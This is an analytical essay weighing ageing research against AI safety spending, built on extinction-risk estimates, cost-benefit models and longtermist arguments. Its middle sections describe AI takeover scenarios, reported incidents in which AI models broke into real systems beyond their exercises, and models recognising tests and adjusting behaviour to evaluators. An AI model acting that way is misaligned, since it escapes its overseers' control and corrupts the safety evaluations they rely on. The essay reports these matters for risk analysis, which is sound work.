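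Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He gives this rough figure because several basic disputes about AI remain open and he does not expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a lower estimate, over ten years, from a researcher leaving Anthropic's safety team.

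Some well-informed people reject such numbers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the threat to humanity as "complete B.S." in 2024, and has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society only as fast as institutions adopt it, which leaves time to correct mistakes. They expect people to stay in control through ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

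Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where AI has to work through slow institutions, as it would in most hospitals, and weaker for a system that acts through computer networks without permission. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition leads every leading company to spend too little on safety, so the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may not be in place.

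These people are not a representative sample. Journalists have more reason to report a 50% chance of extinction than a 1% chance, so the estimates in the news are probably higher than a typical AI researcher's. The reasons behind these estimates deserve more weight than the number of people who have made them.

### How many people would die in a takeover

Christiano's numbers are for an AI takeover rather than for deaths. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run events on Earth as humans do now, and nobody could stop them. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards, but he treats the loss of self-determination as terrible even if everyone lives. Wells's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us, is stronger than the words Wells quotes.

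In "My views on 'doom'" (2023), Christiano estimated a 22% chance that humans would build AI systems that take over, and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. A takeover would therefore have about a 50% chance of killing most people. He estimated a further 9% chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, soon after powerful AI arrives. On these figures, nearly half the risk of mass death comes from causes other than an AI takeover.

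People might die in a takeover because they fought back, because the system killed them first to prevent resistance, or because its industry ruined the environment they depend on. There are also reasons to expect survivors. People would pose little threat to a system firmly in control, and feeding and housing them would take a tiny share of its resources. If training had given it even a slight concern for human welfare, it might keep them alive. But a system might also kill people before its control was secure, while they still posed a threat.

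The fraction who die matters as much to a comparison with ageing as the chance of a takeover:

expected deaths = chance of takeover × average fraction killed × 8.2 billion.

The earlier figure of 820 million expected deaths for a 10% risk assumed that everyone would die. It falls to 410 million if half die on average, and to 41 million if 5% do.

The period a forecast covers matters even more. If Christiano's 10% for the next year is right and a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, the expected loss is 410 million deaths in one year, more than six times the current annual number of deaths from all causes. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to 31 million expected deaths. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, that is 0.4 million a year, which is less than 1% of current deaths and about a thousandth of the figure based on Christiano's estimate.

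### What "speculative" can mean

No AI system has ever taken over, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. People who call deaths from AI speculative may mean this. The lack of past cases makes any estimate uncertain, but it doesn't make the estimate low. A new rocket has no track record before its first flight either, and engineers would be foolish to assume that the flight will succeed.

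They may also mean that the estimate rests on argument. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070, it becomes feasible to build the relevant kind of AI (65%); there are strong incentives to build it (80%); aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%); some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%); this grows until humanity loses power permanently (40%); and the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying them gives

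0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The product is less exact than it looks, since raising the two 40% steps to 60% would more than double it. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. But writing out the steps helps show which ones people disagree about.

The estimates also change with the wording of the question, as the survey of AI authors by Grace and colleagues shows. Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect among members of the public. The median extinction risk was a few percent among people who answered in percentages, but less than one in a million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Most people evidently have no settled estimate. Specialists who have worked through the arguments should be less easily swayed, but the survey of AI authors suggests that wording affects their answers too.

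Finally, "speculative" may mean improbable, and this is the sense in which the word most often misleads. A risk can lack a track record, depend on argument and shift with the wording of a question, and still deserve a probability of 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates McAleese reports, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about one in a million per century, a figure astronomers can support with craters and surveys of the sky. His estimate for AI this century was about 10%, which is poorly supported but much higher.

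Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that neither past frequencies, nor theory, nor expert judgement can justify a number that governments should act on. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between estimates of 5% and 10%, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero, because the decision to go ahead with AI also depends on a judgement of how dangerous it is.

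### What present systems show

AI systems have already done harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the company's Claude Mythos 5 model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Benton cites a larger case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

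Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The cases show that a model can misjudge its situation and that its developers may take months to notice, but breaking into a computer that one believes to be simulated is not evidence of a wish to harm anyone.

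Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. The previous report rated this risk "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

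The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions. The report covers February to July 2026, so the review cannot establish how dangerous later, more capable models will be. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

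### What should change the estimates

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano has cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Such results are evidence about how soon dangerous AI could exist, so they should raise the first of Carlsmith's probabilities. Raising it from 65% to 100% and leaving the others unchanged takes his total from 5% to about 8%. A much higher or lower total would require evidence about whether systems will have bad goals and whether people could stop them.

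Safety tests provide some, but their value depends on how often a dangerous system would pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe system passes its tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass 60% of the time because it can tell when it is being tested, the chance that a system which has passed is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

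If the tests were good enough that a dangerous system passed only 10% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but Christiano says that AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A string of good results is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Even good evidence may not quickly resolve the disagreement between sceptics and people who are worried about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants discussed the question for weeks. Afterwards, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the median worried participant at about 20%. The groups largely agreed about what would happen by 2030, so few events before then could show who was right. But their estimates of the chance of a very bad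 outcome from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so rapid progress since the study should have changed the sceptics' views more than the worried group's.

The most useful new evidence would come from tests with a known answer. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a system and see whether a separate team that hasn't been told the goal can find it. There would be good reason to lower the estimates if teams often succeeded with increasingly capable systems. If they began to fail as the systems improved, passing a safety test would no longer be much evidence that a system was safe.

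## Counting only people now alive, where does money save more lives?

A donor with a million dollars can give it to ageing research or to AI safety. On the person-affecting view, the better choice depends on how much sooner the money would bring a treatment for ageing and how much it would lower the risk of extinction.

### What a day of progress is worth

If an effective treatment for ageing will arrive eventually, bringing it forward by one day saves 100,000 lives on de Grey's figure. To save as many in expectation, an AI safety project would have to cut extinction risk by

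100,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000012, or 0.0012 percentage points.

That is a cut of one in 82,000. Bringing the treatment forward by a whole year would match a cut of 0.45 percentage points, nearly half of a 1% risk. If ageing causes 116,000 to 131,000 deaths a day, the break-even cut for one day rises to 0.0014 to 0.0016 percentage points.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the test easier for AI safety. If the treatment gives an 80-year-old ten more years, and the average person alive has 40 years left, the break-even cut is

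(100,000 × 10) / (8.2 billion × 40) ≈ 0.000003, or 0.0003 percentage points.

The safety project now has to achieve only a quarter as much, because extinction would take away four times as many years per person as the treatment would add.

A fair comparison has to assume the same future medicine for people dying of ageing and for people whom extinction would kill. *A general framework for evaluating aging research part 1* values research by how much sooner it would bring the escape velocity that de Grey describes, and puts life expectancy after that point at about 1,000 years. If each person saved gains 1,000 years, one day's progress is worth 100 million years of life, and the break-even cut rises to 0.03 points, which might seem to reverse the earlier result. But many of the people whom extinction would kill would also have received the treatment. If half of them would have, extinction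 would destroy more than 4 trillion years of life, and the break-even cut falls to about 0.002 points.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

These sums compare the two causes with each other. To judge whether either is worth its cost, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Researchers estimate this value by asking people directly or by studying their choices. Maastricht University's *Why the more we tackle ageing, the more it matters* gives the examples of whether to wear a bicycle helmet and whether to accept a dangerous job.

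US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. This figure is the same for a death from ageing and a death from AI, so it cannot show which cause should come first. It is also based largely on the wages of people in risky jobs. Applying it to 85-year-olds, or to the death of everyone at once, goes well beyond the choices those workers made.

### How much of its income should a society spend on AI safety?

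Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this method to AI. His model has a typical person who can either consume income or use some of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction several years away. The person cares only about their own life. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does the person as much good as the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

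s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption: $10 million divided by the average American's $56,000 a year is about 180. With a 1% risk,

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

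When s is this small, s / (1 − s) is almost equal to s, so the rough answer is to spend 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Jones's baseline is a 1% extinction risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

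Zero is the best answer when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate test is whether the following product is below 1:

share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years of spending × value of removing all of it, in years of income.

At the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the product would be 0.6. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. Most of the zeros therefore come from runs that combine a low risk with spending that hardly works.

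But the model's percentages look too high. By Jones's figures, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each American, or about 12% of GDP per person a year for ten years. Yet in the baseline case, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which removes only a third of the risk. The equations in this March 2025 draft appear to include ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost.

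When all ten years of cost are included, the best level of spending falls to zero at the baseline and in most of the simulated runs. Spending 15.8% is then best at a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk. The rough result needs the same correction, because 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, equivalent to 0.18% a year for a decade. Jones's method therefore still supports very heavy spending for anyone who accepts the higher estimates of AI risk, but much less so at 1%.

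*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk is near the bottom of the range of expert estimates. The calculation assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, so it shows how much safety would be worth but not how far a given amount of money would reduce the risk.

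### Does Covid-19 show what people would pay?

Jones uses the pandemic to make his numbers seem less strange. Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans accepted a loss of nearly 4% of GDP when they cut back on economic activity to limit that risk. If a 0.3% risk justified that loss, a 1% risk from AI would seem to justify at least as large a loss.

Jones concedes that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Willingness to pay during the pandemic is also weak evidence of willingness to pay for AI safety. People who stayed at home had good reason to think they were reducing their own chance of infection, and they saw the benefit within weeks. Someone who pays for AI safety has no such assurance that the work will succeed, and their contribution makes almost no difference to their own risk.

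The comparison also supports spending on ageing. Ageing-related diseases kill between 0.5% and 0.6% of the world's population every year, more than the 0.3% in Jones's example. Covid-19 also mostly killed older people, so in that respect it resembles ageing more than extinction. Anyone who thinks the response to the pandemic was reasonable has reason to spend heavily on both problems, if the spending works.

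### A cost-benefit case without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether preventing catastrophes would pass the test that US agencies already apply to road safety. They want an argument that even voters who care little about the far future could accept. The measures they propose include prototype vaccines, monitoring for new diseases, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

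With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. The package would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people would save 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted.

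They consider most of these assumptions cautious. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost, using the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. But another common method values each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is, at $100,000. This gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

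The answer depends on whether the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend this figure, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it does sound modest, since the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk they estimate for the decade. But the thought experiment restates the claim more vividly without adding evidence that the package would work.

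Shulman and Thornley's package also gives only a small share to AI. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks about as bad as Covid-19. A government could therefore accept the whole package without learning much about whether AI safety is worth the money.

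Applied to AI alone, their method implies that $10 billion of AI work would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points to be worth its cost to living Americans. Worldwide, that reduction would save roughly 97,000 lives in expectation, about as many as making a treatment for ageing available one day sooner.

### What slower ageing would be worth

Scott and colleagues valued slower ageing in the same way, using a value of a statistical life of $11.5 million. They added up the value of each remaining year of life, adjusted for health and the chance of surviving to that year, and gave later years less weight. Slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, of which $29.7 trillion would go to people alive in 2017. Adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion, of which $291.9 trillion would go to people alive in 2017.

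The $29.7 trillion comes to about $90,000 for each living American. Jones's method gives $100,000 for eliminating a 1% risk of extinction. By standard economics, then, slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy is worth about as much to Americans now alive as removing a 1% extinction risk. Slower ageing would benefit other countries too. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, studied a range of countries and valued one more year of life expectancy at about 4% to 5% of GDP a year.

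Scott and colleagues assume that ageing slows immediately. An earlier study phased the improvement in and valued 2.2 extra years for Americans over 51 at $7.1 trillion. After adjusting for the other differences between the two studies, Scott and colleagues put their comparable figure at $21 trillion. Much of the benefit to people who are already old therefore depends on how quickly a treatment arrives and takes effect.

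Ashwin, Ellison and Scott (2025) add in *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing* that progress against ageing makes further progress more valuable, partly because better health makes the later years of life more worth having. But these are increasing returns to medical success, not necessarily to spending. If each new treatment costs much more to discover than the last, each extra dollar may still buy less progress.

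### What a year of life costs

Estimates of what ageing research would achieve per dollar are few and rough. The most explicit is Hourglass Magazine (2018), written by the head of a nonprofit that tests anti-ageing treatments. It considers a treatment that would delay the diseases of old age by ten years and save 176.8 million disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) annually. It then uses a formula for research problems of unknown difficulty:

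cost per DALY = yearly spending / (tractability × yearly benefit).

Tractability reflects how likely a given proportional increase in spending is to succeed. The average value used, 0.56, implies an almost 40% chance that doubling spending would succeed. This average comes from a range between de Grey's optimistic predictions and a British panel's pessimistic ones.

The estimated cost is about $42 per DALY if only research on ageing itself counts as spending. If all research on age-related diseases counts, spending rises to about $104 billion a year and the cost per DALY rises 25-fold to $1,050. One commenter objected to the narrow definition because progress on ageing also depends on stem-cell biology and genetic engineering. However, the estimate counts only the delay in disease, not any extra years of life, so it may understate the value of ageing research.

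*Tentative Thoughts on the SENS Foundation* mentions another estimate of around $50 per QALY for anti-ageing research. It also reports a calculation by the charity evaluator GiveWell that US cancer research had added one year of life for every $2,790 spent. That figure measures past results, so it is better evidence than a forecast, but cancer research may be a poor guide to a smaller and less developed field.

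The costs of established medicine are better documented. The World Bank's *Compendium of Research for the Healthy Longevity Initiative* estimates that extending a package of health measures to 80% of people in every country would cost $5.4 trillion by 2050, or $2,000 per DALY. The table shows how much $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce extinction risk to match each of these estimates. It treats a DALY, a QALY and a year of life as equal, and assumes that each person would lose 40 years of life in an extinction.

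| Use of $1 billion | Cost per year of life | Years gained | Matching cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research, at its past US rate | $2,790 | 0.36 million | 0.0001 points |
| World Bank health package | $2,000 | 0.5 million | 0.00015 points |
| Ageing research, broad definition | $1,050 | 0.95 million | 0.0003 points |
| Ageing research, *Tentative Thoughts* | $50 | 20 million | 0.006 points |
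| Ageing research, narrow definition | $42 | 24 million | 0.007 points |

Some existing treatments are much cheaper than the World Bank's whole package. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* cites an estimate that the most efficient measures against non-communicable diseases could prevent 39 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries for $140 billion, or about $3,600 each. At that price, $1 billion would save 279,000 lives, nearly three times as many as bringing a treatment for ageing forward by a day. Someone who mainly wants to prevent ageing-related deaths soon may therefore do better to fund existing treatments than research.

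To apply the Hourglass formula to AI safety as well, suppose researchers will spend $10 billion before superintelligence arrives, and success would remove a 1% extinction risk, worth 3.28 billion years of life. With the same tractability of 0.56, safety work costs about $5 per year of life, far less than the $42 for ageing. But nobody knows either tractability to within a factor of ten, and if safety is a tenth as tractable, its cost rises to $54, which makes ageing research slightly cheaper on the narrow definition.

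### How good is the evidence for each guess?

Ageing research at least produces measurable results, already in mice and perhaps in people through a trial like TAME. We can still only guess whether treatments that work in mice will work in people. The United Nations' *The Biology of Aging* (2025) reports criticism that the field's optimism comes more from a wish to attract large-scale funding than from demonstrated benefits in humans.

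Researchers have tried to improve the guess by asking experts. For a project called Silver Linings, Raiany Romanni-Klein interviewed 102 scientists about how long particular advances would take and how much funding they would need (AFAR, *Scholar-in-Residence Raiany Romanni-Klein, PhD, launches interactive Silverlinings.bio tool*). The project estimates that slowing ageing by one year would bring $27 trillion in long-term returns and save 1.72 million American lives by 2050. *The Economics of Longevity* (Breen, 2026) reports that experts thought reversing ageing by five years would cost between $1 billion and $50 billion, with only 8% expecting it to cost more.

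If they are right, ageing research is very good value even at $50 billion. But the highest estimate is fifty times the lowest, and scientists who study ageing have a stake in the answer. *Mechanisms of Aging*, a review by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, takes no strong view on whether nearer-term or longer-term work on ageing offers more benefit per dollar.

The evidence on AI safety is weaker still. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it moved early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one scenario and from 75% to 51% in another. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan describes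 them as a conditional scenario built on judgements of risk, not as estimates of the real probability. Some safety research may also make AI more capable, so part of the money could bring the danger closer.

Researchers could show that safety methods were improving by testing them on systems with deliberately hidden goals, but estimating how much the improvement changed extinction risk would still require judgement. If no catastrophe occurred, it could be impossible to tell whether safety research had prevented one or the danger had never been real. A trial can show that an ageing drug has failed, but a donor to AI safety may never learn whether the money made a difference.

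Because the evidence is weak, the size of the risk matters more, since it determines how effective safety work has to be. If the risk of extinction is 5%, $1 billion of safety work would match even the estimate of $42 per DALY for ageing research if it reduced the risk by one part in 700. That seems a small reduction, so someone who believes the risk is this large has good reason to think that AI safety saves more years of life per dollar for people now alive. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same money would have to reduce the risk by about one part in 50, which is much harder to assume. But if ageing research costs $1,050 per DALY, one part in 1,300 would be enough. When the risk is low, the better use of money therefore depends as much on the cost of progress against ageing as on how much safety work can achieve.

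## How much changes when future generations count?

All the comparisons so far leave out people who have not been born. If a treatment for ageing arrives a year early, it benefits people who would have died during that year, but later generations would get it anyway. Preventing extinction saves people alive now and also allows later generations to exist. Anyone who holds the impersonal view must therefore count those future people almost entirely on the AI safety side of the comparison.

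### Why safety beats speed in "Astronomical Waste"

The classic version of this argument starts with the number of people who could live if humanity spread beyond Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, 10²³ could be alive at once. If each person lived for a century, that would be 10²³ lives per century, or more than 10¹³ per second.

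Computers could support far more lives. Bostrom cites an estimate that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸, which Bostrom converts to roughly 10²⁹ lives per second of delay. The argument works even with the smaller, biological figure.

If these lives would be good ones, every second of delay in settling the stars wastes more than ten trillion of them. That is over 200,000 times the number of people who die from ageing in a year. This seems to be an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible, whether or not that technology cures ageing.

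Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small slice of the future and an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years. A delay of d years then wastes d billionths of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total in expectation, so the two are equal when

d = 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years.

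Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that for a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

At today's rate, ageing would kill about 450 trillion people in 10 million years. Few people would accept that many deaths for one percentage point of safety. Shulman and Thornley similarly object that the longtermist argument would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to set policy.

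The same paper gives a different answer for the person-affecting view. If nobody alive when it was written lives to see the stars settled, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of those six billion people. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not automatically come first, and the best use of someone's effort would depend on what they were well placed to do.

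He then questions the assumption that nobody alive today will benefit. He thinks forecasts of technology are so unreliable that it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that breakthroughs will let some people alive today survive that long. Those people could gain enormously, but only if they did not die of old age first. Someone who holds the person-affecting view then has to consider speed as well as safety, and balance deaths from ageing against the risk of extinction.

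### The case for strong longtermism

Bostrom addresses his conclusion mainly to utilitarians. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. They argue that in today's most important decisions, the best options are those that are best for the far future (more than about a century away), and that most of their benefit comes then.

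Greaves and MacAskill consider futures that range from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest futures account for most of the expected number of lives even when they are very unlikely. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, but they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust such scenarios.

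For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The money would therefore cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would cut it by one in a trillion, which is worth 100 lives if the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. Their benchmark for doing good in the near term is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000.

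| Lives saved per $100 | Future of 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Ageing research would not change the result much. At the most favourable estimate of $42 per year of life, $100 buys 2.4 years, or about 0.06 of a life if each person saved has 40 years left.

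With only 10¹⁴ future lives, bednets save more lives per dollar than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic prevention. AI safety is the only one of the three long-term projects that still saves more than bednets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets do. They consider that combination unreasonably pessimistic, and most of the forecasts described earlier support them on the size of the risk. Even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI, 0.38%, is higher than the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume.

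### How many generations does it take?

Far fewer than 10²⁴ future lives are enough to show how the comparison with ageing changes. The table below starts with the 8.2 billion people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, and adds future generations of the same size with lifespans of 80 years. The last row adds 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years, Bostrom's later estimate for a population of one billion that stays on Earth for a billion years.

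The last two columns show how large a cut in extinction risk would do as much good as progress against ageing. In one column, that progress is a treatment that arrives a day sooner and adds ten years to each of 100,000 lives. In the other, it is $1 billion of ageing research, at a cost of $42 per year of life.

| Who counts | Years of life lost in an extinction | Cut that matches one day's progress | Cut that matches $1 billion of research |
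|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.33 trillion | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Plus one generation | 0.98 trillion | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Plus ten generations | 6.9 trillion | 1 in 6.9 million | 1 in 290,000 |
| Plus 10¹⁶ lives | 1 million trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 42 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk from advanced AI by 1 in 100,000. That is worth much less than ageing research at $42 per year of life if only people now alive count, or if the next generation counts too. AI safety is worth more once about three future generations count. At the current 132 million births a year, that many people will be born in under two centuries. Someone could therefore reject the idea of settling the galaxy and still favour AI safety because they care about people up to their great-grandchildren's generation.

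The result is sensitive to both the guessed reduction in risk and the cost of ageing research. If the money cut the risk by only 1 in a million, about 36 future generations would have to be counted for AI safety to come out ahead. If it cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 and ageing research cost $1,050 per year of life, AI safety would be ahead even if only people alive today were counted. With 10¹⁶ future lives, reasonable changes to the costs make no difference, so the argument depends on whether that number is believable.

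### What if humanity dies of something else?

Humanity would have to survive every danger in ten million centuries to last a billion years, and this century's AI is only one of those dangers. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists' calculations largely ignore the others. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

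If the risk stayed at 20% a century, the expected number of future lives would fall from Bostrom's 10¹⁶ to about 4 billion. At 1% a century, it would be about 100 billion. Thorstad also notes that birth rates are falling almost everywhere. In one projection he cites, each generation is smaller than the last, so only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if nothing kills humanity off.

A high risk of extinction also makes it less valuable to survive this century, which seems backwards at first. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad explains why with a simple model. Each century of human life has the same value v, and the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then

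v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk per century, r, is 20%, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. If v is the value of one century, the gain is exactly f × v, whatever the value of r. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, because people would still face the risk in each later century.

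This is a strong objection to the claim that nothing else matters, but it doesn't make future people unimportant. With 10 billion people on Earth and a risk of 20% a century, Thorstad's method still gives about 40 billion expected future lives, containing roughly twelve times as many years as everyone now alive has left. In the comparison above, cutting the risk by 1 in 180,000 would then match $1 billion of the most promising ageing research. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, AI safety would still come out ahead, but by less than a factor of two. With the birth projection, the two would be about equal, because 20 to 30 billion people is about three generations, which is the break-even point.

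### A time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control their technology, and that those that survive this "time of perils" become much safer. If so, surviving the next century or two could lead to a very long future.

Thorstad calculates how much difference this makes. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% a century for as long as the perils last.

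| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short and the risk after it very low. Thorstad compares the situation to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If that lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive, because a long life may follow. But if it lasts a year, almost nobody will survive, and it makes more sense to enjoy the days that are left.

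Thorstad doubts the arguments that the period of danger will be short. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk a thousandfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come mainly from new technology, which safety research can also produce. Each country also has a reason to let others pay for safety.

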